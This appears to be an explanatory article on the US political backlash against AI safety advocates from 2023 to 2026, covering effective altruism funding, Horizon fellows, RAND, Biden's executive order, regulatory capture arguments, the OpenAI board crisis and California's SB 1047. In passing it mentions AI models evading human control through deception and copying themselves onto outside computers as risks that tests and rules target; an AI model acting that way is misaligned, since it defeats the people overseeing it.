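# The political backlash against AI safety advocates in the United States, 2023 to 2026

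## Who the AI safety advocates are and what influence they had gained

AI safety advocates are people and groups who push for policies to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction. In 2023 they became a visible force in American politics, and an opposition soon organized against them. It included technology investors, part of the AI industry, free-market conservatives and, for different reasons, academics who thought that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already doing. Opponents called the advocates "doomers", a hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. By September 2026 the dispute had reached the top of the federal government. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump told Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking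 over was "a hoax", according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

There are two broad explanations for the backlash against AI safety advocates. One is that the advocates provoked it by winning too much, too visibly. The other is that companies and their political allies would have fought AI regulation no matter who proposed it. Deciding between them requires first knowing who the advocates were and what they had won before their opponents organized.

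### The advocates and their money

Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety advocacy came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. AI became a cause largely through "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. On this view, extinction would prevent all the lives that might have followed, so even slightly reducing its probability can seem a better use of a donation than most alternatives.

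Many effective altruists went to work at AI companies because they believed the technology could do enormous good but could also end in disaster. The movement also had political liabilities. Its best-known champion had been Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until he was convicted of fraud. In a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, 70% of effective altruists leaned left.

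The largest funder by far is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, on current course, over $1 billion in 2026. The next-largest donor in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million in 2025. Because one funder was so dominant, critics could easily describe dozens of separate organizations as a single network. But most of the growth in its budget since 2024 came after the opposition had formed, so that growth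 can't have started the opposition.

Another group is the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of their leaders say openly that their product could be catastrophic. Anthropic is the clearest case. Scribner reports that *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, though neither of the siblings who run it, Dario and Daniela Amodei, identifies as an effective altruist. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The companies disagreed on policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

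### The opponents

Investors had the most direct stake because they profit when the young AI companies they fund grow. A rule that slows that growth, or that only a rich incumbent can afford to follow, costs them money. David Sacks, a venture investor who later became Trump's AI czar, began to speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The industry was split. Meta gave away the weights of its models (the learned numbers that make a model work), and a developer that does this cannot take a model back or control what others do with it. Any rule that held developers responsible for later misuse would have hurt Meta's approach the most.

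Free-market conservatives distrusted a new layer of federal control over a technology in which they wanted the United States to outrun China.

The critics on the left wanted more regulation, but for different problems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, worried about biased decisions, misinformation, copyright and privacy in systems already in use. Like the investors, they suspected that rules against far-off catastrophe would entrench the biggest AI companies, but they did not want to leave the industry alone, as the investors did.

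### What the advocates had won by the end of 2023

Opponents could point to four things.

- From mid-2022, sponsored staff in Washington. Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in its first class, working on AI or biosecurity: two in Congress, three in federal agencies and ten in think tanks. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) gives the cost as $2,869,940. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took the program over, and its second class had 20 fellows, according to a Horizon notice in the forum post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. By October 2023 Horizon fellows sat in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators on whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer leaned for AI legislation.
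- On May 30, 2023, the statement on extinction risk. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it began, and it went on to rank that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.
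- On October 30, 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, which obliged developers to report very large training runs to the government.
- On November 1, 2023, the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, to develop standards for testing models and to evaluate the most advanced ones. Its announced tasks included no power to license a model or to block one.

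The fellowships are the hardest of these to assess. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a supporter's account, argues that the program fills a gap, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. The first class looks mixed, with five of the 15 fellows working on biosecurity and one on a project on equity in civic technology. Yet Heinrich's fellow supported the Senate AI Caucus, which is about as close to drafting AI law as a junior aide can get. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* called the fellows "a small army".

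Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was the only one of the four with legal force over companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which is the advocates' central fear.

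Until the Secretary set a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers of these models had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense.

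That requirement obliged developers to report, but they did not need permission to train or release anything. It was a small part of a very long order whose eight guiding principles included workers' interests, civil rights, privacy and competition. Trump rescinded the whole order on the day he took office, January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A conservative who had never heard of effective altruism could have wanted it rescinded because of its passages on equity.

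### Regulatory capture

Investors and critics on the left both alleged regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it governs, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on testing, lawyers and audits. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion a year, but more than the entire revenue of a startup that brings in $1.5 million. When the startup closes or sells itself, the large company has one less competitor, so its executives might welcome the rule or even ask for it.

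The two sides disagreed over the example's assumption that the rule applies to both firms. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued in 2023 that rules aimed at frontier models burden only companies with vast resources and leave small developers free. The threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations, partly supports him. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes some 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, far more than the startup in the example will ever spend on computing.

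A startup with a billion dollars of venture capital might reach the threshold, and those are the startups that large investors care about most. The threshold could also change, because the order required the Secretary to update it as needed. Even a fixed threshold would cover poorer firms as chips got cheaper. Licensing, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed, would burden companies more than reporting, because a company that must wait for a permit loses time as well as money.

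The accusation usually combines the claim that a rule would favor the incumbents with the claim that the incumbents or their friends want it for that reason. The arithmetic is relevant only to the first claim. A company may sincerely fear its own technology and also profit from a rule that keeps others out, and an outsider can't easily tell which of these motivated it.

### Why the states became the main arena

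Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules. A president ordinarily can't preempt state law alone, because that takes an act of Congress or an agency rule authorized by one.

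If Congress does not act, states may legislate within constitutional limits. Most bills in Congress need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and few pass. By the end of 2023, Congress had held hearings and closed-door forums but enacted no law governing the safety of frontier models. In many states, one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, so a bill can become law within a year of its introduction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, and few developers could afford to stay out of its market, so a California statute would work much like a national one. SB 1047, the state's 2024 bill on the largest models, raised that prospect.

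Blocking bills in Congress was therefore not enough for the opponents. They had to win in one statehouse after another or persuade Congress to preempt state laws. Seeking preemption put them in an odd position, because they wanted less regulation but now needed a federal law. It also gave the advocates leverage, because their allies in Congress could demand federal safeguards in exchange for their votes.

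### Counter-mobilization and the backlash thesis

Political scientists use the term counter-mobilization for organized political action by people who oppose the gains, or the expected gains, of another organized group. *Countermobilization* (Patashnik 2023) studies it in American policy from abortion rights to the Affordable Care Act, and argues that policies themselves provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or challenge existing arrangements to which people are strongly attached. By the end of 2023, the AI safety advocates' gains, some reporting duties and a testing institute, had imposed few losses on opponents. The other two triggers fit better, because American software companies were used to releasing products without asking the government first. Even a reporting rule could look to them like the start of broader regulation, which is why the definition has to include expected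 gains.

The size of a backlash is not a reliable measure of the gains that provoked it. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) followed 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States from 1945 to 2015. It found marked asymmetries in how the two sides developed, although earlier theorists had expected a movement and its opponents to develop roughly in parallel. A well-funded side with an existing lobby can respond to its opponents' modest gains with a much larger campaign.

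The backlash thesis is the claim that the safety advocates' own influence caused the opposition to them. The strong version is that nothing comparable would have happened without them. A weaker version, which is easier to defend, is that some fight over AI regulation was coming anyway, but the advocates affected when the opposition came, what it attacked and what it called its enemies. The rival explanations are that companies resist costly rules and new presidents undo their predecessors' work. Nolan and Forlini report two further worries in the Trump administration, that regulation would cede ground to China and that a slowdown in AI could bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares. Neither worry depends on who the advocates are or how they worked.

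Four kinds of observation would help test the thesis. The most obvious is opponents' own explanation of why they got involved. If investors and officials cite the fellowships, the extinction statement or Biden's order, that would support the thesis, though perhaps only weakly. Fighting a secretive ideological network is a more politically appealing motive than protecting a portfolio, so people may claim it even when their real concern is their investments.

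The timing of the opposition is useful evidence of what caused it, because timing is hard to fake. Opposition that organized before the advocates had won anything can't have been a response to their gains, while opposition that surged within weeks of a particular gain probably was, at least in part. But 2023 was also the first full year of ChatGPT, when the money at stake in AI was growing very fast, so a good deal of lobbying would have begun then anyway.

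The opponents' choice of targets is better evidence of their motives. If the safety advocates had provoked them, they would probably focus on the advocates' own measures, such as compute thresholds, safety testing and duties on frontier developers. Opponents of regulation in general would probably put as much effort into fighting laws on algorithmic discrimination, privacy or deepfakes, which have other sponsors. If a single campaign attacks all of these together, the advocates are at most one of its causes.

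The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is to look at whether similar opposition arises where safety advocates are absent. Technology companies have fought state privacy laws and social media rules, and worries about extinction played no part in those fights. If they involved the same firms, the same demand for preemption and comparable sums of money, then the AI fight needs no special explanation. If the AI fight was much larger or more personal, the advocates may explain the difference, but so could the far greater sums invested in AI.

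## Accusations of capture and doomerism in 2023

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to require companies like his to get a license. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted a new agency that would license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing used in training, but he preferred one based on ability, so that a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create a new biological agent would need a license.

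Sam Altman anticipated the objection that licensing would favor large companies. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that Congress should avoid a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, also wanted licenses but warned of regulatory capture, with so much burden "that only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that federal agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. By the fall, however, he had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal in proposing licenses. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency.

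Critics made the capture charge as soon as licensing was proposed, before the extinction statement, Biden's executive order or the AI Safety Institute existed. Those later gains for safety advocates can't have caused the suspicion, though they may well have spread it.

### Ng, LeCun and Andreessen

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked at Google Brain and once taught Altman, made the accusation most bluntly. In a late October interview reported by SiliconANGLE (2023), he said that two bad ideas, that AI could wipe out humanity and that burdensome licensing was the answer, combined into a "massively, colossally dumb idea". He said large companies that would rather not compete with open-source AI were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider quoted him calling that fear a weapon for lobbyists, though he also said he favored "thoughtful regulation".

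Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" in June, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In an October 29 post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He wrote that the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were instead "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. According to DailyAI, he expected a few companies on the American West Coast and in China to control what everyone reads and sees if regulation killed open-source AI.

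Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a director of Meta, set out the theory behind the accusation of capture in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on June 6, 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He borrowed a model that the economist Bruce Yandle had published in 1983 to explain why both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists wanted people to stop drinking, and bootleggers wanted legal sellers closed so that they could sell more themselves. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that profited the bootleggers.

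In Andreessen's version, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from competition. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which he said had left the biggest banks bigger. He also suspected many of the Baptists, because he thought anyone who received a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger too.

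The model was politically useful because it let Andreessen make two charges at once that don't fit together very well. He could accuse the "bootleggers" of cynically protecting a market and the "Baptists" of being doomers who sincerely believed in something like an apocalyptic religion. He did call the AI risk movement a cult.

His second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, came out on October 16 and was much broader. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called blocking such AI "a form of murder". He listed existential risk as an enemy, along with sustainability, tech ethics, social responsibility and the precautionary principle. The June essay reads like a response to the safety advocates, but the manifesto, published only four months later, reads like the work of someone who would have opposed most regulation of technology whoever proposed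 it.

### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen also publicly supported effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose name parodies effective altruism. It began in 2022 among mostly pseudonymous posters. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified its best-known poster, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then started an AI hardware company. Verdon argued from thermodynamics that life and civilization grow by capturing ever more energy, that humans do this through technology and markets, and that governments should not try to steer or slow the process. Followers called their opponents "decels" as well as doomers. Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto.

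This was thin philosophy, since people need not want something just because nature tends toward it. But it gave engineers and investors who disliked the safety advocates a shared name and a set of insults, which they had lacked. They still had little presence in Washington. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a feature from around the end of 2023, the economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said that many people in technology disagreed with the advocates but had no funding or organizations "to make a counter-position".

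In December 2023, Meta and IBM launched an international consortium to promote open-source AI. IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, said that open-source developers believed there was "a cabal" against them. That month, Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm would back political candidates who supported its view of technology and oppose those who did not.

### Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellows

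Earlier accusations had targeted companies and their chief executives. On October 13, 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico extended them to junior staff in Congress with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the Horizon Institute and was using it to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes the arrangement legal by letting nonprofits cover the pay of people working in government.

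Besides the fellows with Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Bordelon found one in Blumenthal's office who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal was drafting the licensing plan, and his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with it. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Young's fellow specialized in biosecurity and, the senator's office said, had little to do with AI policy.

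Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push Congress toward licensing. She said that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because fellows might help write laws that affected their backers' investments. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, objected mainly to the lack of disclosure.

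Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the funder's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that the idea that it or its grantees were after money was "misguided". He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake to his charity, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied screening applicants for their views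 on AI risk, and he and Levine noted that other groups, such as TechCongress, also pay for fellows.

Politico found a document that is hard to reconcile fully with Horizon's denial of screening. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also wrote that the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document does not show that candidates without those interests were rejected, but it does suggest that the funder hoped to attract people who shared its interests.

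The article gives no example of a fellow changing a bill. The spending was also modest by industry standards. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than twenty times what the first class of fellows cost. The method was not new either. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) had already described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an investor in AI companies, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Still, fellows have closer access than lobbyists, who have to ask for a meeting, because they are already in the office when the senator's staff discuss the bill.

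### RAND and the House Science Committee

The evidence of influence is stronger for the think tank RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was prominent in effective altruism and that September joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, saying that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked them to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the document was not yet final.

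In mid-December Politico reported that RAND staff had also given the White House substantial written drafts for Biden's executive order, above all for the section on reporting duties. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND's role made it an "influence operation", a quote Liberty Nation repeated. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the Politico story in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) and added that the order contained all six policies Alstott had recommended to the Senate in September 2023. If Politico's account is right, people close to effective altruism drafted binding rules for AI companies. That is a real success for the advocates and fair to criticize, but it is weaker evidence of capture because the rules also applied to OpenAI and Anthropic.

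On November 2, staff at NIST, the agency that housed the new AI Safety Institute, told the House Science Committee that NIST intended to give research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition. On December 14 six lawmakers, including the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST in protest. They complained that AI safety researchers often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". The letter did not name the groups, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two anonymous sources who said RAND was one of them. NIST answered that it was looking at ways to hold a competition and had decided nothing. In an updated version of the story, a RAND spokeswoman said the committee had misrepresented RAND.

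The letter was the first formal pushback in Congress, and it was bipartisan and rather narrow. The lawmakers wanted open competition and better science, and did not ask NIST to drop the institute. They sent the letter even though their committee had a Horizon fellow of its own that fall.

### The charge from the left and from the right

Most of the critics in Bordelon's article came from the left, as did much of the early criticism elsewhere. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in July that much of the extinction talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" and wanted attention to bias, privacy and disinformation.

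These critics worried about distraction as much as capture. Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so any time spent on extinction would leave less for other AI issues. Representative Ted Lieu of California believed that the people who warned him about existential threats were sincere, but he noticed that very few of them ever asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

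Conservatives used the same reporting to raise different concerns. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold Bordelon's story as one about a "left-wing" billionaire's network. Cruz agreed with Raji that the new rules would protect established AI companies, but he thought their deeper purpose was to control speech. He called NIST's safety standards "woke" and quoted Vice President Harris's remarks in Britain about disinformation as proof. Harris had criticized the focus on existential risk on the same trip, so Cruz was attributing to safety advocates a position much closer to that of their left-wing critics.

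The right was also divided. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, sided with the advocates and said of those who accused them of distracting Congress, "I think those people are full of it." His colleague Zach Graves was far more skeptical. Although the two camps of critics could not have agreed on a bill, both could make the same funder look sinister, and a conservative could now cite a Berkeley researcher on AI bias for support.

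### Testing the capture argument

Put together from Ng, LeCun, Andreessen and Raji, the capture argument goes roughly like this:

1. Safety rules cost small firms more than large ones.
2. Large firms know this.
3. So they, or their allies, promote fear of AI in order to get such rules.
4. So nobody should trust the fear.

Whether the claim about costs is true depends on the rule. A high computing threshold like the one in Biden's order spares most startups. A licensing requirement threatens competition more, because the agency decides who may enter the market and the incumbents already have lawyers and safety teams. Open-source developers have a separate problem that has little to do with size. Marcus wanted an agency with the authority to recall products after release. That power would affect Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, more than a small company that keeps its model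 on its own servers.

Large firms knew about these effects, as Altman himself explained them to the Senate, but they drew different conclusions. Meta and IBM resisted, and Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing. Each company's position fitted its business fairly well, which supports the suspicion that self-interest shapes lobbying. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described both sides as trying to shape the rules in their own favor. These divisions weaken the claim that "Big Tech" as a whole was behind the fear.

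The step from knowing to promoting fear is the weakest in the accusation, because it is a claim about motives and the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. At the hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman published that in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, when he had no AI company to protect. The accusation fits Hinton even less well, because he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) covered his quarrel with Ng, in which he made this point.

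*Time* reported in June 2023, however, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, so its support for regulation had limits. OpenAI seems to have been seeking rules it could accept, but the lobbying does not show that it invented the dangers of AI.

Critics rarely considered that some advocates may want a concentrated industry for safety's sake. Hanson said that many effective altruists think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". Altman similarly told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier brings dangers but makes them easier to watch. Someone with this view would support rules that help incumbents even if they didn't expect to profit from them. People who worry about monopoly have good reason to object to such rules, but accusing these supporters of greed doesn't address their safety argument.

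Even if every executive were a bootlegger, AI could still be dangerous, just as drinking can ruin lives whether or not bootleggers profit from a ban. An interested party's warning does deserve less weight, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. If a disinterested scientist would sound the alarm 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it was not, the scientist's warning should raise that estimate to 50%. If an executive who profits from alarm would also sound it 90% of the time when the danger was real, but 60% of the time when it was not, the executive's warning should raise the estimate only to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, the warning would be evidence of safety only if the executive were more likely to give it when there was no danger, and a profit motive alone does not make that so.

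Any discount for self-interest applies to everyone who has a stake. LeCun worked for Meta, the company with the most to lose from limits on open models, and Andreessen's firm invested in AI startups. Their interests don't prove them wrong, and neither do Altman's prove him wrong. The capture argument is a good reason to read a proposed rule closely and ask who could comply with it, but it is little help in deciding whether advanced AI is dangerous. The same was true when David Sacks used it against Anthropic in October 2025.

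### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of an effective altruist charity. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and both women had agreed to leave the board.

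The directors never said safety was the reason for the firing. The interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, denied that it was over a specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm's review in March 2024 attributed it to a breakdown of trust. Because the board explained so little, other people offered their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, wrote within days that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back AI's benefits for the world. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) treated the firing as a clash between altruism and commerce at a company recently valued at $86 billion.

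The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 hurt the advocates badly, and the directors were partly to blame. People in the movement had argued for years that an AI company needed a board able to overrule its investors. OpenAI's board did so, but it made no public case for its decision and had to reverse it within a week. Investors who had found the advocates merely irritating now had an example of what they might do with power. Coming a year after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, the firing also made effective altruists look unfit to run organizations with large sums of money at stake.

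The episode should also have weakened the capture argument, since people whose job was to protect OpenAI's market position would hardly have fired its chief executive and nearly driven out its staff. Critics mostly kept making both accusations. When Cruz wrote to RAND ten months later, he cited McCauley, who held a position there, as evidence of the think tank's ties to OpenAI, and mentioned that she had just left OpenAI's board.

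## California's SB 1047 and the 2024 election

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, after publishing an outline the previous September. A June bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists three outside groups as sponsors, which in California help shape a bill and lobby for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that had published the extinction statement; Encode Justice, an organization of young activists; and Economic Security California Action, which mostly campaigns on economic inequality. The list of sponsors openly connected the bill to AI safety advocates, whereas critics of Biden's order had needed leaked emails and anonymous sources to make that connection.

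### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new AI model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the operation counts from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

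The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from model conduct with little human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

Under SB 1047, developers had to protect a covered model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test it for the risk of critical harm, all before training it. They had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before releasing the model, they had to assess it and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical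 harm. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill did not require the state's permission to train or release a model, so it was milder than the licensing that Sam Altman had asked Congress for in 2023.

The bill gave enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm had occurred. Developers could not punish employees who reported violations to the state or warned about dangerous models, even models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

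Wiener changed the text several times, mostly to meet objections, so a criticism that was fair in April could be wrong by September.

| | April 16 | July | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as July |
| Fine-tuned models covered | No separate threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
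| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, no perjury clause |
| Shutdown | All copies in the possession of "a person" | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
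| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a new board | An existing agency, under the board |

### The campaign against it

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill as soon as Wiener unveiled it in February, while startups and their investors became vocal only in late spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) argued in April that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. This timing weakens the capture argument, which holds that large companies wanted the bill in order to shut out smaller rivals.

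In June, Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The industry group Chamber of Progress started a petition the same week, as *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported. Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) reported that Wiener compared the two camps to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent him 14 pages of legal objections. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of opposition to AI bill 1047* (2024), which was sympathetic to the opponents, described a wave of white papers, op-eds and open letters from around the same time.

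Meta warned that SB 1047 could make California unfavorable to AI development, and Google also raised concerns. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. That was consistent with Altman's request for federal licensing. But Congress was not close to enacting such a system, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the only safety bill with a chance of becoming law.

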